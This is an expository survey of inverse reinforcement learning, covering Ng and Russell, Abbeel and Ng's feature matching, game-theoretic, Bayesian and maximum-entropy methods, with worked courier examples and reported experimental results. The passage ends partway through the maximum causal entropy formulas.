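Suppose a courier's deliveries average 30 minutes and 2 euros in tolls, and the courier minimises minutes + v × euros. If the algorithm tries v = 0, the best policy ignores tolls and might average 24 minutes and 9 euros. The courier can be optimal only if 30 + 2v ≤ 24 + 9v, so v must be at least about 0.86. If the algorithm tries a very high v, the best policy might avoid tolls completely and take 40 minutes. Then 30 + 2v ≤ 40, so v is at most 5. The traces don't have to record which routes the courier rejected, because planning with each wrong guess for v produces an alternative for comparison.

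Ng and Russell tested the third algorithm on a continuous version of the grid. After about 15 rounds, they could no longer detect a difference in value between the optimal policy and the policy trained on the inferred reward, both measured by the true reward. They did not prove that the algorithm would always do this well, and a performance guarantee came only with work from 2004 to 2007.

All these tests were favourable to the method, because the demonstrator was a program that actually maximised a reward and the researchers had either the exact dynamics or a simulator. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for future research.

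Later tests of the first algorithm gave mixed results. Zhu and colleagues ran it on a 16 by 16 grid with 10% random moves. It took 1.65 seconds and recovered a reward with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one. On this measure, proportional rewards score 1 and a random reward would score around 0. The best policy for the recovered reward matched the expert's in 94% of states. The program requires the expert's action to be optimal in every state, so the remaining 6% are probably ties, in which the recovered reward makes another action equally good.

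Ties become a problem when researchers have to estimate the dynamics. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generated random tasks with five states and five actions, and others with seven of each. They inferred rewards using estimated dynamics, then checked whether the expert's policy was optimal for those rewards under the true dynamics. Ng and Russell's program succeeded far less often than an alternative that required a margin of at least 1 in every state. With enough samples, the alternative succeeded in almost every trial. Ng and Russell's program allows a margin of zero, so a small error in the estimated dynamics can turn a tie into a preference for the wrong action. However, Komanduru and Honorio used only tasks in which some reward makes the expert's action strictly best in every state, as their method requires.

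### Is a reward the best description of a task?

Ng and Russell stated the premise that the reward is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task, and Abbeel and Ng repeated it in 2004.

"Succinct" means that the reward is a shorter description than the policy. In the 5 by 5 grid, the true reward is a single non-zero number, while the policy lists a direction for each of the 24 other squares. But deriving those directions from the reward also requires a planning algorithm and the dynamics, which take far more than 24 numbers to write out. The reward is therefore shorter only if the learner already knows the dynamics. Some policies are also short, such as "Always choose B", which is no longer than the reward that explains it.

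"Robust" means that the description stays correct when conditions change a little, as the courier's v does when a bridge closes. Robustness protects against changes in the environment but not against mistakes in the inferred reward. Arora and Doshi warn that two mostly similar rewards can lead to considerably different behaviour.

"Transferable" covers larger changes, such as a different agent or new places. Arora and Doshi suggest that a second agent can use the reward unchanged if it has the same environment and goals, and may otherwise need to extend it to new states. In the two-district example, the courier's true reward would correctly predict what happens when C becomes available, but an inferred reward may be any of those that fit, and they disagree about C. The algorithms use a margin and a penalty to select a reward, so the one they return may not be the true reward that the premise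 is about. Ng and Russell did not test transfer, because they evaluated each inferred reward in the environment where they had inferred it.

Rewards of this kind also cannot define some tasks. Suppose that cars on an empty island must either all keep left on every road or all keep right on every road. A reward that makes both conventions optimal makes either side optimal on each road, so any mixture of the two is also optimal. Ho, Littman and colleagues proved that such exceptions exist whether a task is a set of acceptable behaviours, as here, or a ranking of behaviours or of individual traces. The designer would have to choose one side for the island, or add the side a driver has used so far to the state.

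## 2004 to 2007: matching the expert without knowing the reward

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng proved that a learner can do nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own unknown reward, without identifying that reward. The learner only has to match the expert's feature expectations, such as a courier's average discounted minutes and tolls. This made the choice among the rewards that fit the traces less important.

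### Why matching the totals is enough

Abbeel and Ng assume that the researcher knows the k features in the reward w · φ(s) but not the weights w. Each feature lies between 0 and 1. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so the reward at each step lies between −1 and 1. Weights that meet this condition are admissible. A policy's value is w · μ(π), so if μE stands for the expert's feature expectations, the imitation gap is

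V(πE) − V(π) = w · (μE − μ(π))

The researcher doesn't know w but can measure the mismatch, μE − μ(π). Let ‖x‖ be the length of a list of numbers, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two lists is never larger than the product of their lengths, and the length of w is at most 1. Therefore

if ‖μE − μ(π)‖ ≤ ε, then V(π) is within ε of V(πE) for every admissible w

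Suppose that a learner's trips match a courier's averages to within 0.2 minutes and 0.05 euros. The courier's cost is minutes + v × euros, so the learner's average cost differs from the courier's by at most 0.2 + 0.05v. If v is no more than 7, the difference is at most 0.55 minutes, whatever v is. (The weights 1 and v would need rescaling to be admissible, but the reasoning is the same.)

This argument holds even if the expert isn't optimal. If the features depend only on states, the traces also don't need to include the expert's actions, whereas behaviour cloning needs them.

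### The max-margin algorithm

To estimate μE, the researcher adds up the discounted features along each trace and averages the totals over all traces. Traces can be short, because discounting makes later steps negligible. With γ = 0.9, everything after the first 44 steps adds less than 0.1 to a feature's total. Abbeel and Ng's main algorithm then works as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
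2. Find the weights w, with length at most 1, for which the expert's value exceeds the value of every policy found so far by the largest possible margin t.
3. Stop if t is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w · φ, compute its feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 resembles a step in Ng and Russell's trace-based algorithm, but the limit on the length of w turns the linear program into a quadratic one. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses the same computation to separate two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here, one group contains only the expert's feature expectations and the other contains those of the learner's policies. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* therefore describes the reward as a classifier that tells the expert from the learner. Adversarial imitation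 later developed this idea much further.

When the algorithm stops, the list contains, for every admissible w, at least one policy whose value is within ε of the expert's. But the right policy depends on w, which is still unknown. One solution is to have a person inspect the policies and choose one. Abbeel and Ng show that the person only needs to inspect a well-chosen subset of at most k + 1 policies.

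The other solution is to mix the policies. Before each run, the learner draws one policy at random, using fixed probabilities, and follows it to the end. The mixture's feature expectations are the average of its component policies' feature expectations, weighted by those probabilities. A second quadratic program finds the probabilities that bring this average closest to μE. The remaining distance is at most ε, so the performance guarantee holds for the mixture under every admissible choice of reward weights.

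### The projection version

Abbeel and Ng also give a version that needs no quadratic program during its rounds. It keeps a running average μ̄ of the feature expectations found so far and uses the remaining mismatch as the weights:

w = μE − μ̄

The algorithm finds the best policy for these weights, then moves μ̄ to the point closest to μE on the line from μ̄ to that policy's feature expectations.

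For example, suppose a courier spends each period of a shift in district A, B or C and can start in any of them. The three features record which district the courier is in. With γ = 0.9, the discounted totals add up to 10, and the expert's totals are 6 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. The learner starts with the policy of always waiting in A.

| Round | Running average (A, B, C) | Distance from expert | Weights (A, B, C) | Best policy for those weights |
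|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 0, 0 | 5.10 | −4, 3, 1 | Always B |
| 2 | 6.5, 3.5, 0 | 1.22 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | Always C |
| 3 | 5.87, 3.16, 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.13, −0.16, 0.03 | Always A |

After two updates, the learner is within 0.21 of the expert. The weights change completely from round to round because they describe what the current mixture lacks rather than what the expert wants. No informative reward of this form explains this expert, because a courier who is free to wait anywhere would divide the time like this only if all three districts were equally good.

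The resulting mixture waits in A on about 59% of shifts, in B on 32% and in C on the rest. It never changes district during a shift, although the expert may do so every day. These three features can't distinguish the two patterns. If customers in every district need a visit every day, the true reward depends on something the features leave out, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

A mixture also requires the vehicle to draw a new driving style before each trip, which is an odd way to drive. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) showed how to turn any mixture into one ordinary policy with the same value. In each state, the new policy chooses each action in proportion to how often the mixture takes that action there, giving less weight to later visits.

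### How many rounds and how many traces

Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions stop after a number of rounds that grows no faster than

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε))

The projection version gets closer to the expert each round because each new policy is the best one for the weights μE − μ̄, so it scores at least as well as the expert under those weights. Its feature expectations therefore lie at least as far as μE in the direction from the running average μ̄ to μE, and moving μ̄ towards them reduces the distance to μE. While that distance is above ε, each round divides it by at least √(1 + (1 − γ)²ε²/k).

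With 10 features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the distance starts at no more than 31.6 and falls by at least 0.05% per round, so the algorithm needs at most about 6,900 rounds. Abbeel and Ng used only 30 rounds in their driving tests.

Later work improved the limit without changing the method much. Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, gave every policy found so far equal weight in the average, which reduces the limit in this example to 1,000 rounds. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, recognised the projection version as a case of an optimisation method published in 1956. They added steps that remove weight from unhelpful policies. The number of rounds then grows only with log(1/ε), although the rate also depends on the geometry of the task. This version converged faster in their tests on a small grid and a driving simulator.

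The second theorem concerns the number of traces. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's value falls short of the expert's by no more than ε if the number of traces m satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

The proof allows half of ε for errors in estimating μE and half for imperfect matching. In any one trace, a feature's total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to be from its expected value. With m traces, all k averages are within ε/(2√k) of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ, which puts the estimate of μE within a Euclidean distance of ε/2 from its true value.

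The formula does not include the number of states. If the dynamics are known and the same k features describe the reward, a city with a million junctions needs no more traces than a town with a hundred. A method that only copies the expert uses a table with a separate entry for each junction.

The formula still requires a lot of data. With k = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, it gives 2,000 × log(400), or about 12,000 traces. Even this ε is a fairly loose standard, at a tenth of the largest possible value, 10. In their driving test, Abbeel and Ng used a single two-minute demonstration with 15 features. The theorem gives a number of traces that is always enough, so a particular task may need fewer. A long drive also includes many traffic situations, but it counts as one trace in the proof because those situations are not independent.

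Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how loose such formulas are. They used random 9 by 9 grids in which the values of two policies can't differ by more than 20. With one demonstration, the best existing formula for the projection method gave an upper limit of 142.59 on the loss, which is uninformative because it exceeds 20. Brown and Niekum instead estimated which rewards were plausible given the demonstration and obtained a limit of 0.94. The older formula would need 23,146 demonstrations to match that. However, the new limit is a weaker guarantee, because it covers 95% of the plausible rewards instead of every admissible one. It held in about 98% of their trials.

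### A large grid and five driving styles

Abbeel and Ng first tested their method on a 128 by 128 grid. An agent chose among four directions, but 30% of the time it moved at random. They divided the grid into 64 square regions, each with its own feature, and gave a few randomly chosen regions a positive reward. The expert followed the optimal policy.

They compared the method with three ways of copying:

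- Repeat the expert's action in any square the expert has visited, and move at random elsewhere.
- In each region, choose directions at random with the frequencies that the expert used there.
- In each region, always choose the expert's most common direction.

The apprenticeship method came close to the expert's performance after a few traces, far fewer than the copying methods needed. The formula requires about 100,000 traces to guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of the largest possible value. The two methods that copied region by region never reached the expert's level. Abbeel and Ng attribute this to the methods' policy class, since a single rule for all 256 squares of a region can't steer towards a particular exit.

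The setup of this comparison favoured reward inference. Its learner had the exact dynamics, an exact planner and features that could represent the true reward exactly. The copying methods had none of these, and none could generalise flexibly from one square to similar ones. The results therefore show the combined benefit of reward inference, known dynamics and a good reward class.

The second test used a simulated highway on which the learner's car always travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than the other traffic. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The features recorded the car's lane, whether it was off the road, and the distance to the nearest car in its lane. After 30 rounds, the researchers inspected the policies and chose one for each style.

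| Style | Collisions: expert | Collisions: learner | Right lane: expert | Right lane: learner | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.598 | 0.604 | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.470 | 0.576 | +0.234 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.706 | 0.745 | −0.106 |
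| Right lane nasty: drive off the road, return to hit cars | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.291 | 0.267 | +0.108 |
| Middle lane: ignore other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.009 |

The lane figures can be read as shares of driving time. Most of the matches are close, though the nasty learner spent 32% of its time in the middle lane and the expert spent 47%. The weights also make sense, with collisions weighted negatively for the careful drivers, positively for the aggressive ones and close to zero for the driver who ignored other cars. However, Abbeel and Ng stress that their theory does not guarantee anything about the weights. They also had no true reward for scoring the policies, so they judged success by watching the learner drive and comparing feature expectations.

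### Where the guarantee stops

Like other classical methods, this one needs the dynamics or a simulator. It also needs accurate planning. In *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, Ambainis and Lim (2025) analysed a version whose planner has error εRL. Ignoring logarithms, their upper bound on the number of rounds is proportional to 1/(ε² − εRL). For ε = 0.1, the bound requires a planner error below 0.01.

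The learner must also be able to match the expert. Arbital gives the example of a video game in which a person sometimes collects a star that the learner can't reach. The star is then the clearest difference between them, so the inferred reward may depend on stars alone. A learner trained on that reward could end up with very few points, even if it could have scored as highly as the person.

The choice of features is another weak point. If the true reward differs from the best weighted sum of the features by up to e at each step, the loss can increase by as much as 2e/(1 − γ). For e = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, this is 1, a tenth of the largest possible value. A separate feature for every state would remove this error, but k would then equal the number of states. On the 128 by 128 grid, the formula would give about 44 million traces for the same standard as before.

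More recent methods learn the features from data. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, still use the mismatch between expert and learner as the reward weights, but they train the features and the policy together. On ten simulated control tasks, with one demonstration each and no record of the expert's actions, their method scored 16% higher on average than its competitors. It also did better than behaviour cloning, which was given the actions, but it trained for a million simulator steps per task, while cloning used none. The guarantee applies only if the learned features can represent the true reward, which nobody can check without knowing that reward.

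Even good features can mislead when demonstrations are few. Brown and Niekum recorded one short drive in which a car avoided collisions but changed lanes at random. They ranked three policies by their largest mismatch with the drive on any single feature, which is the worst possible loss when the absolute weights add up to 1. A policy that kept to the right-hand lane and never hit anyone came last, with a mismatch of 5.51. A policy that tried to hit cars scored 4.11, and one that ignored other cars scored 1.93. The car is always in some lane but rarely in a collision, so differences in lane choice produced larger mismatches than collisions did.

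Finally, the guarantee covers the learner's policy in the environment of the demonstrations, but not the reward that produced that policy. In the district example, suppose A closes after round 3. The latest weights are −0.16 for B and 0.03 for C, so planning with them would send the courier to C for the whole shift, even though the expert had spent three times as long in B as in C. The proof therefore supports the claim that searching through rewards is an efficient way to imitate an expert in a known environment, but not the broader claim that an inferred reward carries over to new circumstances.

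### A game against the worst reward

Syed and Schapire pointed out another drawback in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007): matching keeps the learner's performance close to the expert's, even when the expert is poor. Suppose that a courier averages 30 minutes and 2 euros per trip, but could average 27 minutes and 1.5 euros with better planning. The better plan costs less for every v of zero or more. A feature-matching learner would still waste time and money to match the courier's averages of 30 minutes and 2 euros.

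Syed and Schapire instead look for the policy that beats the expert by as much as possible under the least favourable reward. They require the researcher to define each feature so that more of it is never bad, for example "minutes saved" instead of "minutes". The weights are then non-negative and add up to 1. The objective is

v* = the maximum over policies π of the minimum over weights w of w · (μ(π) − μE)

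This is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. One player chooses a policy, or a mixture of policies, and the other chooses weights that make it look as bad as possible compared with the expert. The second player is a mathematical device, not another road user. In the courier's case, the better plan saves 3 minutes and 0.5 euros. If both units count equally, the worst choice is to put all the weight on euros, so v* is at least 0.5.

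The value v* is never negative. For any fixed weights, the best policy does at least as well as the expert. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game is the same whichever player commits first. A single mixture of policies must therefore do at least as well as the expert for all weights at once.

Listing every policy to solve the game directly is impossible, since even 20 states with 4 actions each allow about a trillion deterministic policies. Syed and Schapire use the multiplicative-weights algorithm, which Freund and Schapire had developed for very large games:

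1. Give all k features equal weight.
2. Find the best policy for the current weights.
3. Compare its feature expectations with the expert's.
4. Multiply each feature's weight by a factor that is smaller the further the policy is ahead of the expert on that feature, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds and return an equal mixture of the T policies.

If the policies keep falling behind the expert on one feature, such as safety, its weight grows until it affects which policy the planner chooses. Over many rounds, the policies score almost as low on average under the changing weights as they would under the worst fixed weights. Because the learner finds the best policy for the current weights in each round, the final mixture of policies does well even under those worst weights.

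With probability at least 1 − δ, the mixture's value is at least V(πE) + v* − ε if

T ≥ 4.5 log(k) / (ε′(1 − γ))² and m ≥ 2 log(2k/δ) / (ε′(1 − γ))²

Here ε′ is ε/3 if the features can represent the reward exactly and all the calculations are exact, and smaller otherwise. At the earlier settings, this formula gives about 10,800 traces for 10 features and 14,000 for 64, while Abbeel and Ng's gives 12,000 and 100,000. Syed and Schapire believed that their improved trace count also applied to the projection method. The number of rounds is a clearer improvement because it grows with log k instead of k log k, though this matters mainly when there are many features. For the same accuracy, the limit for Syed's later averaging method is similar at 10 features but more than three times as high at 64.

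Syed and Schapire tested both methods in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and didn't care about collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Demonstrations | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
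| Fast expert | Projection | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast expert | Multiplicative weights | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad expert | Projection | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad expert | Multiplicative weights | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Multiplicative weights | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method reproduced both experts, including their faults. The game-based learner improved on both, but its results with the bad expert were the same as with no expert, so those demonstrations apparently added nothing. That improvement came from the researchers' decision to define speed as good and collisions and grass as bad. The fast expert's demonstrations did affect the result, since the learner kept up the expert's speed and allowed some collisions.

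A researcher who isn't sure whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative. If every feature has its negative, v* is zero and the learner goes back to imitating the expert. To beat the expert, the algorithm therefore needs some knowledge of the reward beyond what the traces supply.

Syed and Schapire also sketched a version for unknown dynamics. It estimates the dynamics from the expert's traces and treats any action the expert rarely took as leading to a dead end. The number of traces needed for their guarantee then grows with the cube of the number of states, so it no longer has the advantage of depending only on the features.

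In 2008, Syed and colleagues solved the same game with one linear program, whose variables are the discounted numbers of times the learner takes each action in each state. On a 128 by 128 grid with 64 regions, this took 80 seconds, compared with 308 for the fastest version of multiplicative weights. But the linear program found a worse policy than multiplicative weights in a driving test with a poor expert, who cared only about speed. The researchers scored the policies with 10,000 randomly drawn sets of weights, and the average value was 8.25 for the expert, 8.84 for the linear program and 9.83 for multiplicative weights. The two methods can give different results because several policies can satisfy the guarantee they share.

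## 2007 to 2016: experts who make mistakes, and adversarial imitation

Feature matching tolerates an imperfect expert but doesn't reveal what that expert wants. Methods that try to recover the reward, such as Ng and Russell's linear program, assume that the expert never makes a mistake. If a courier carelessly pays a single toll, that choice can contradict the courier's other choices and leave no value of v that fits them all. Real records contain many such contradictions, because people get distracted, misjudge traffic or know things that the researcher's model leaves out.

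From 2007, researchers working on this problem replaced the optimal agent with one that takes better actions more often. In the standard version, called the Boltzmann or noisily rational agent, the probability of an action is

π(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / (sum of exp(β Q*(s, a′)) over all actions a′)

Q*(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. The sensitivity β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. An agent with β = 0 acts at random, and one with a very high β acts almost optimally.

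Suppose that the courier counts a euro as 3 minutes (v = 3) and has a sensitivity of 0.2 per minute. The free 20-minute road costs 20, and the 12-minute road with a 5-euro toll costs 12 + 15 = 27. The free road is better by 7 minutes, so the courier takes it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−0.2 × 7)) ≈ 0.80

This probability would be 55% if the free road were better by only 1 minute, and 98% if it were better by 20 minutes. The worse a mistake is, the less likely it is in this model.

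If the courier takes the free road on 80 days out of 100, strict optimality allows only v = 1.6, the value at which the two roads tie, whereas the Boltzmann model with β = 0.2 gives v = 3. With β = 0.4 the model gives about 2.3, so a wrong assumption about the courier's sensitivity, β, leads to a wrong estimate of v. Data on choices between two free roads of different lengths would help the researcher estimate β, because those choices depend on β but not on v.

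The model also treats mistakes as random. If the courier always forgets that one road has a toll, the inferred reward will favour that road.

### A probability for every reward

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the Boltzmann model to give every possible reward a probability instead of choosing one. They start with a prior, which describes how plausible each reward is before anyone looks at the traces. If the expert's policy doesn't change over time, the probability of the traces under a reward R is the product of the probabilities of the individual actions. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, the probability of each reward in light of the traces:

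P(R | traces) ∝ P(R) × π(a₁ | s₁, R) × π(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Suppose that the courier's v can only be 1, 3 or 6, that each value is equally likely at first, and that β is 0.2. The courier refuses to pay 5 euros to save 8 minutes, then pays 1 euro to save 7 minutes, then pays 5 euros to save 6 minutes.

| v | Prior | After the first two choices | After all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 20% | 64% |
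| 3 | 33% | 40% | 34% |
| 6 | 33% | 40% | 2% |

The third choice no longer breaks the method. It makes v = 6 very unlikely and v = 1 the most probable value, even though v = 1 implies that the first choice was a mistake.

A learner still has to act on a single policy. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the highest expected value is the optimal policy for the average reward under the posterior. The value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, so averaging the rewards first gives the same result as averaging the values. The original two choices did not determine whether the courier would prefer a free 25-minute road or a 20-minute road with a 2-euro toll. The average v here is about 1.8, so the learner should take the toll road, at an expected cost of 23.5, although there is still a 36% chance that the free road suits the courier better.

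The prior can include knowledge about the task. A Laplacian prior, for example, favours rewards close to zero. Ramachandran and Amir showed that if the expert is optimal and the whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's linear program returns the most probable reward under this prior. The penalty on large rewards, which looked like an arbitrary choice in 2000, therefore corresponds to assuming that rewards close to zero are more likely.

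With a separate reward for each state, listing every possibility is impossible. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through the rewards instead:

1. Start from a random reward and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a slightly different reward.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal for it. If not, update the policy, which usually takes only a few steps.
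4. Move to the proposed reward if its posterior probability is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and average the rewards visited.

In the long run, the walk spends time at each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. For a uniform prior, Ramachandran and Amir proved that the number of steps needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states, provided that the largest allowed reward shrinks as states are added. They considered this condition harmless because dividing every reward by 1,000 leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the same division makes a Boltzmann agent almost indifferent between actions unless β rises to compensate. The proof keeps β fixed, so in large tasks the guarantee applies mainly to experts who act nearly at random.

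They tested the method on random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect simulated expert. One had stopped learning before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The inferred rewards were closer to the true ones than those from Ng and Russell's method, and the resulting policies lost less value. Neither expert followed the Boltzmann formula, so the method tolerates some error in its model of mistakes, at least when the demonstrators are programs.

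### Bayesian methods since 2024

Planning again for each new reward makes this approach slow. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) states that researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments.

The method in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids most of the planning by searching over the values Q* instead of the rewards. Going from a reward to Q* requires a planner, but the reverse takes one line:

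R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the largest Q*(s′, a′) in the next state)

If a courier's best route to the destination takes 12 minutes, and the first street on it leads to a junction 10 minutes from the destination, driving down that street must take 2 minutes (ignoring discounting). The method scaled better than PolicyWalk and also worked in continuous state spaces.

It still relied on random sampling, which becomes slow when there are many unknowns. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) instead trained a neural network to output an approximate posterior. For any state and action, the network gives an average for Q*, its uncertainty, and how it varies with Q* at other states and actions. This was the first Bayesian method to learn from raw pixels. Its tests included a highway simulator and two Atari games.

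A researcher can also use a posterior to choose which demonstration to request next. One earlier rule was to request traces through states where the expert's actions were hardest to predict. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this rule can prevent learning altogether. A courier's choice between two identical free roads is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but it reveals nothing about v. In their grid example, an agent in a "jail" square can't leave whatever it does, so its actions there are unpredictable, and a researcher following the rule can keep requesting demonstrations from that square forever.

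Their own rule picks the starting state whose trace should give the most information about whether the learner's current action in each state is right, nearly right or wrong. They proved an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed for a policy that is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. No earlier method for choosing demonstrations had such a guarantee for experts who make mistakes. The proof assumes finitely many states, known dynamics and a known β.

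### The least committed distribution over routes

A Bayesian method considers many possible rewards, whereas the more widely used alternative returns only one. That alternative addresses a different ambiguity, which arises because many patterns of behaviour have the same feature expectations. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by driving in circles on one trip and avoiding interstates and bridges on all the others.

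To rule out such solutions, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution over paths with the highest entropy among all those that match the expert's totals. Entropy is the sum of −P(ζ) log P(ζ) over all paths ζ. It is highest when the probabilities are as even as possible, so the chosen distribution shows no preference beyond what the features require. If actions have certain outcomes, the solution is

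P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Here f(ζ) lists the path's feature totals, θ lists the weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential follows from maximising entropy under the constraints. A small increase in P(ζ) changes the entropy at a rate of −log P(ζ) − 1 and the matched totals at a rate of f(ζ). At the optimum, the change in entropy must balance the changes in the totals, weighted by θ, so log P(ζ) equals θ · f(ζ) plus a constant. The reward uses these same weights. For the courier with v = 3 and β = 0.2, they are −0.2 per minute and −0.6 per euro, which again gives the free road a probability of 80%.

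The best weights are those that make the recorded paths most probable. The gradient of the average log probability is simple:

gradient = (expert's average feature totals) − (model's average feature totals)

If the courier takes the free road on 80 days out of 100, the average toll is 1 euro. With v = 1, the model predicts the toll road 65% of the time, for an average toll of 3.23 euros. The gradient for euros is therefore −2.23, so the next step makes tolls less attractive. At v = 3, the model's average toll is 0.99 euros, so learning practically stops.

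On a road network, the number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so the algorithm avoids listing them:

1. Work backwards from the destination, computing for each junction the total weight, exp(θ · f), of all paths from there.
2. At each junction, give each action a probability equal to its share of that weight.
3. Work forwards from the start, using these probabilities to compute how often the model visits each road.
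4. Multiply the visits by the roads' features to get the model's totals.
5. Adjust θ along the gradient and repeat until the totals match.

When actions have deterministic outcomes, this search can't get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the global one. Once the totals match, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies, and the learner has a single stochastic policy instead of a mixture of policies.

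The path formula and the Boltzmann formula can give the same route different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes, two of which share their first street. The path formula gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann formula splits the probability equally between the two first streets, so the route with its own first street gets 50% and the others get 25% each. They regard this as a flaw, because equally good routes should be equally likely. However, if the two routes that share a street differ by only one block, a driver may think of them as a single route, which makes the Boltzmann probabilities look more reasonable.

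### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, collected over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. Their map had over 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and assumed that all drivers shared the same weights. After discarding about 30% of the trips as too short, circular or noisy, they trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403.

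Given the start and destination of a trip, the model's most likely route covered 78.8% of the distance the driver drove. The fastest route covered 72.4%. An earlier method, which looks for a reward under which the driver's route scores clearly higher than every other route, reached 75.3%, and the Boltzmann model reached 77.7%. Allowing for mistakes therefore helped, but the two models that do so differed by only about one percentage point.

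All these competing methods plan routes using some cost. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* adds a comparison with Markov models that copy drivers, predicting the next turn from how often drivers made each turn at that junction, given either the preceding streets or the destination. In this study, Ziebart and colleagues trained on 80% of the trips and added features for time of day, traffic reports and individual road segments.

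| Method | Next turn correct | Route distance matched | Routes at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Markov model | 86.2% | 62.5% | 30.1% |
| Fastest route | not tested | 72.5% | 44.0% |
| Inferred reward | 93.2% | 82.6% | 61.0% |

Dividing the map into four million destination areas, which should have made the Markov models' predictions more precise, lowered their accuracy on turns from 85.8% to 59.3% because few past trips matched any given case. The inferred reward function assigns the same value to similar roads everywhere, so trips on one side of the city can help predict routes on the other.

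The researchers also used the reward to guess where a driver was going, based on which destinations made sense of the route so far. After a tenth of the trip, these guesses were off by 6.7 km on average, compared with 7.7 km for a system designed for the purpose. After 80% of the trip, the two were almost equally accurate.

This is evidence that inferring a reward can beat copying on human data, but the copying methods were weak. They kept a separate count for each junction, so they couldn't use data from one junction at similar ones. A cloned policy with road features and the destination as inputs might have done much better. The reward-based model also had a complete map and a planner, so we can't tell from the study how much of its advantage came from the reward.

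### When the outcome is uncertain

On a road map, the outcome of each turn is nearly certain. When outcomes are random, the 2008 method multiplies a path's weight by the probability of the events along it. Gleave and Toyer explain that the resulting agent takes too many risks, because a good enough outcome can outweigh its low probability.

Suppose the main road always takes 20 minutes, while a shortcut takes 5 minutes half the time and 45 minutes the other half. The shortcut is worse on average, at 25 minutes. With β = 0.2, the 5-minute trip has a weight of 0.5 × exp(−1), or 0.18, and the main road has a weight of exp(−4), or 0.02. The 2008 formula therefore predicts that the courier will take the shortcut 91% of the time, as if the courier could choose how long the shortcut takes.

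Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by maximising only the uncertainty in the agent's actions, given what the agent knows when it takes each one. The solution is a softened version of ordinary planning:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected V(s′))

V(s) = log of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions a

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

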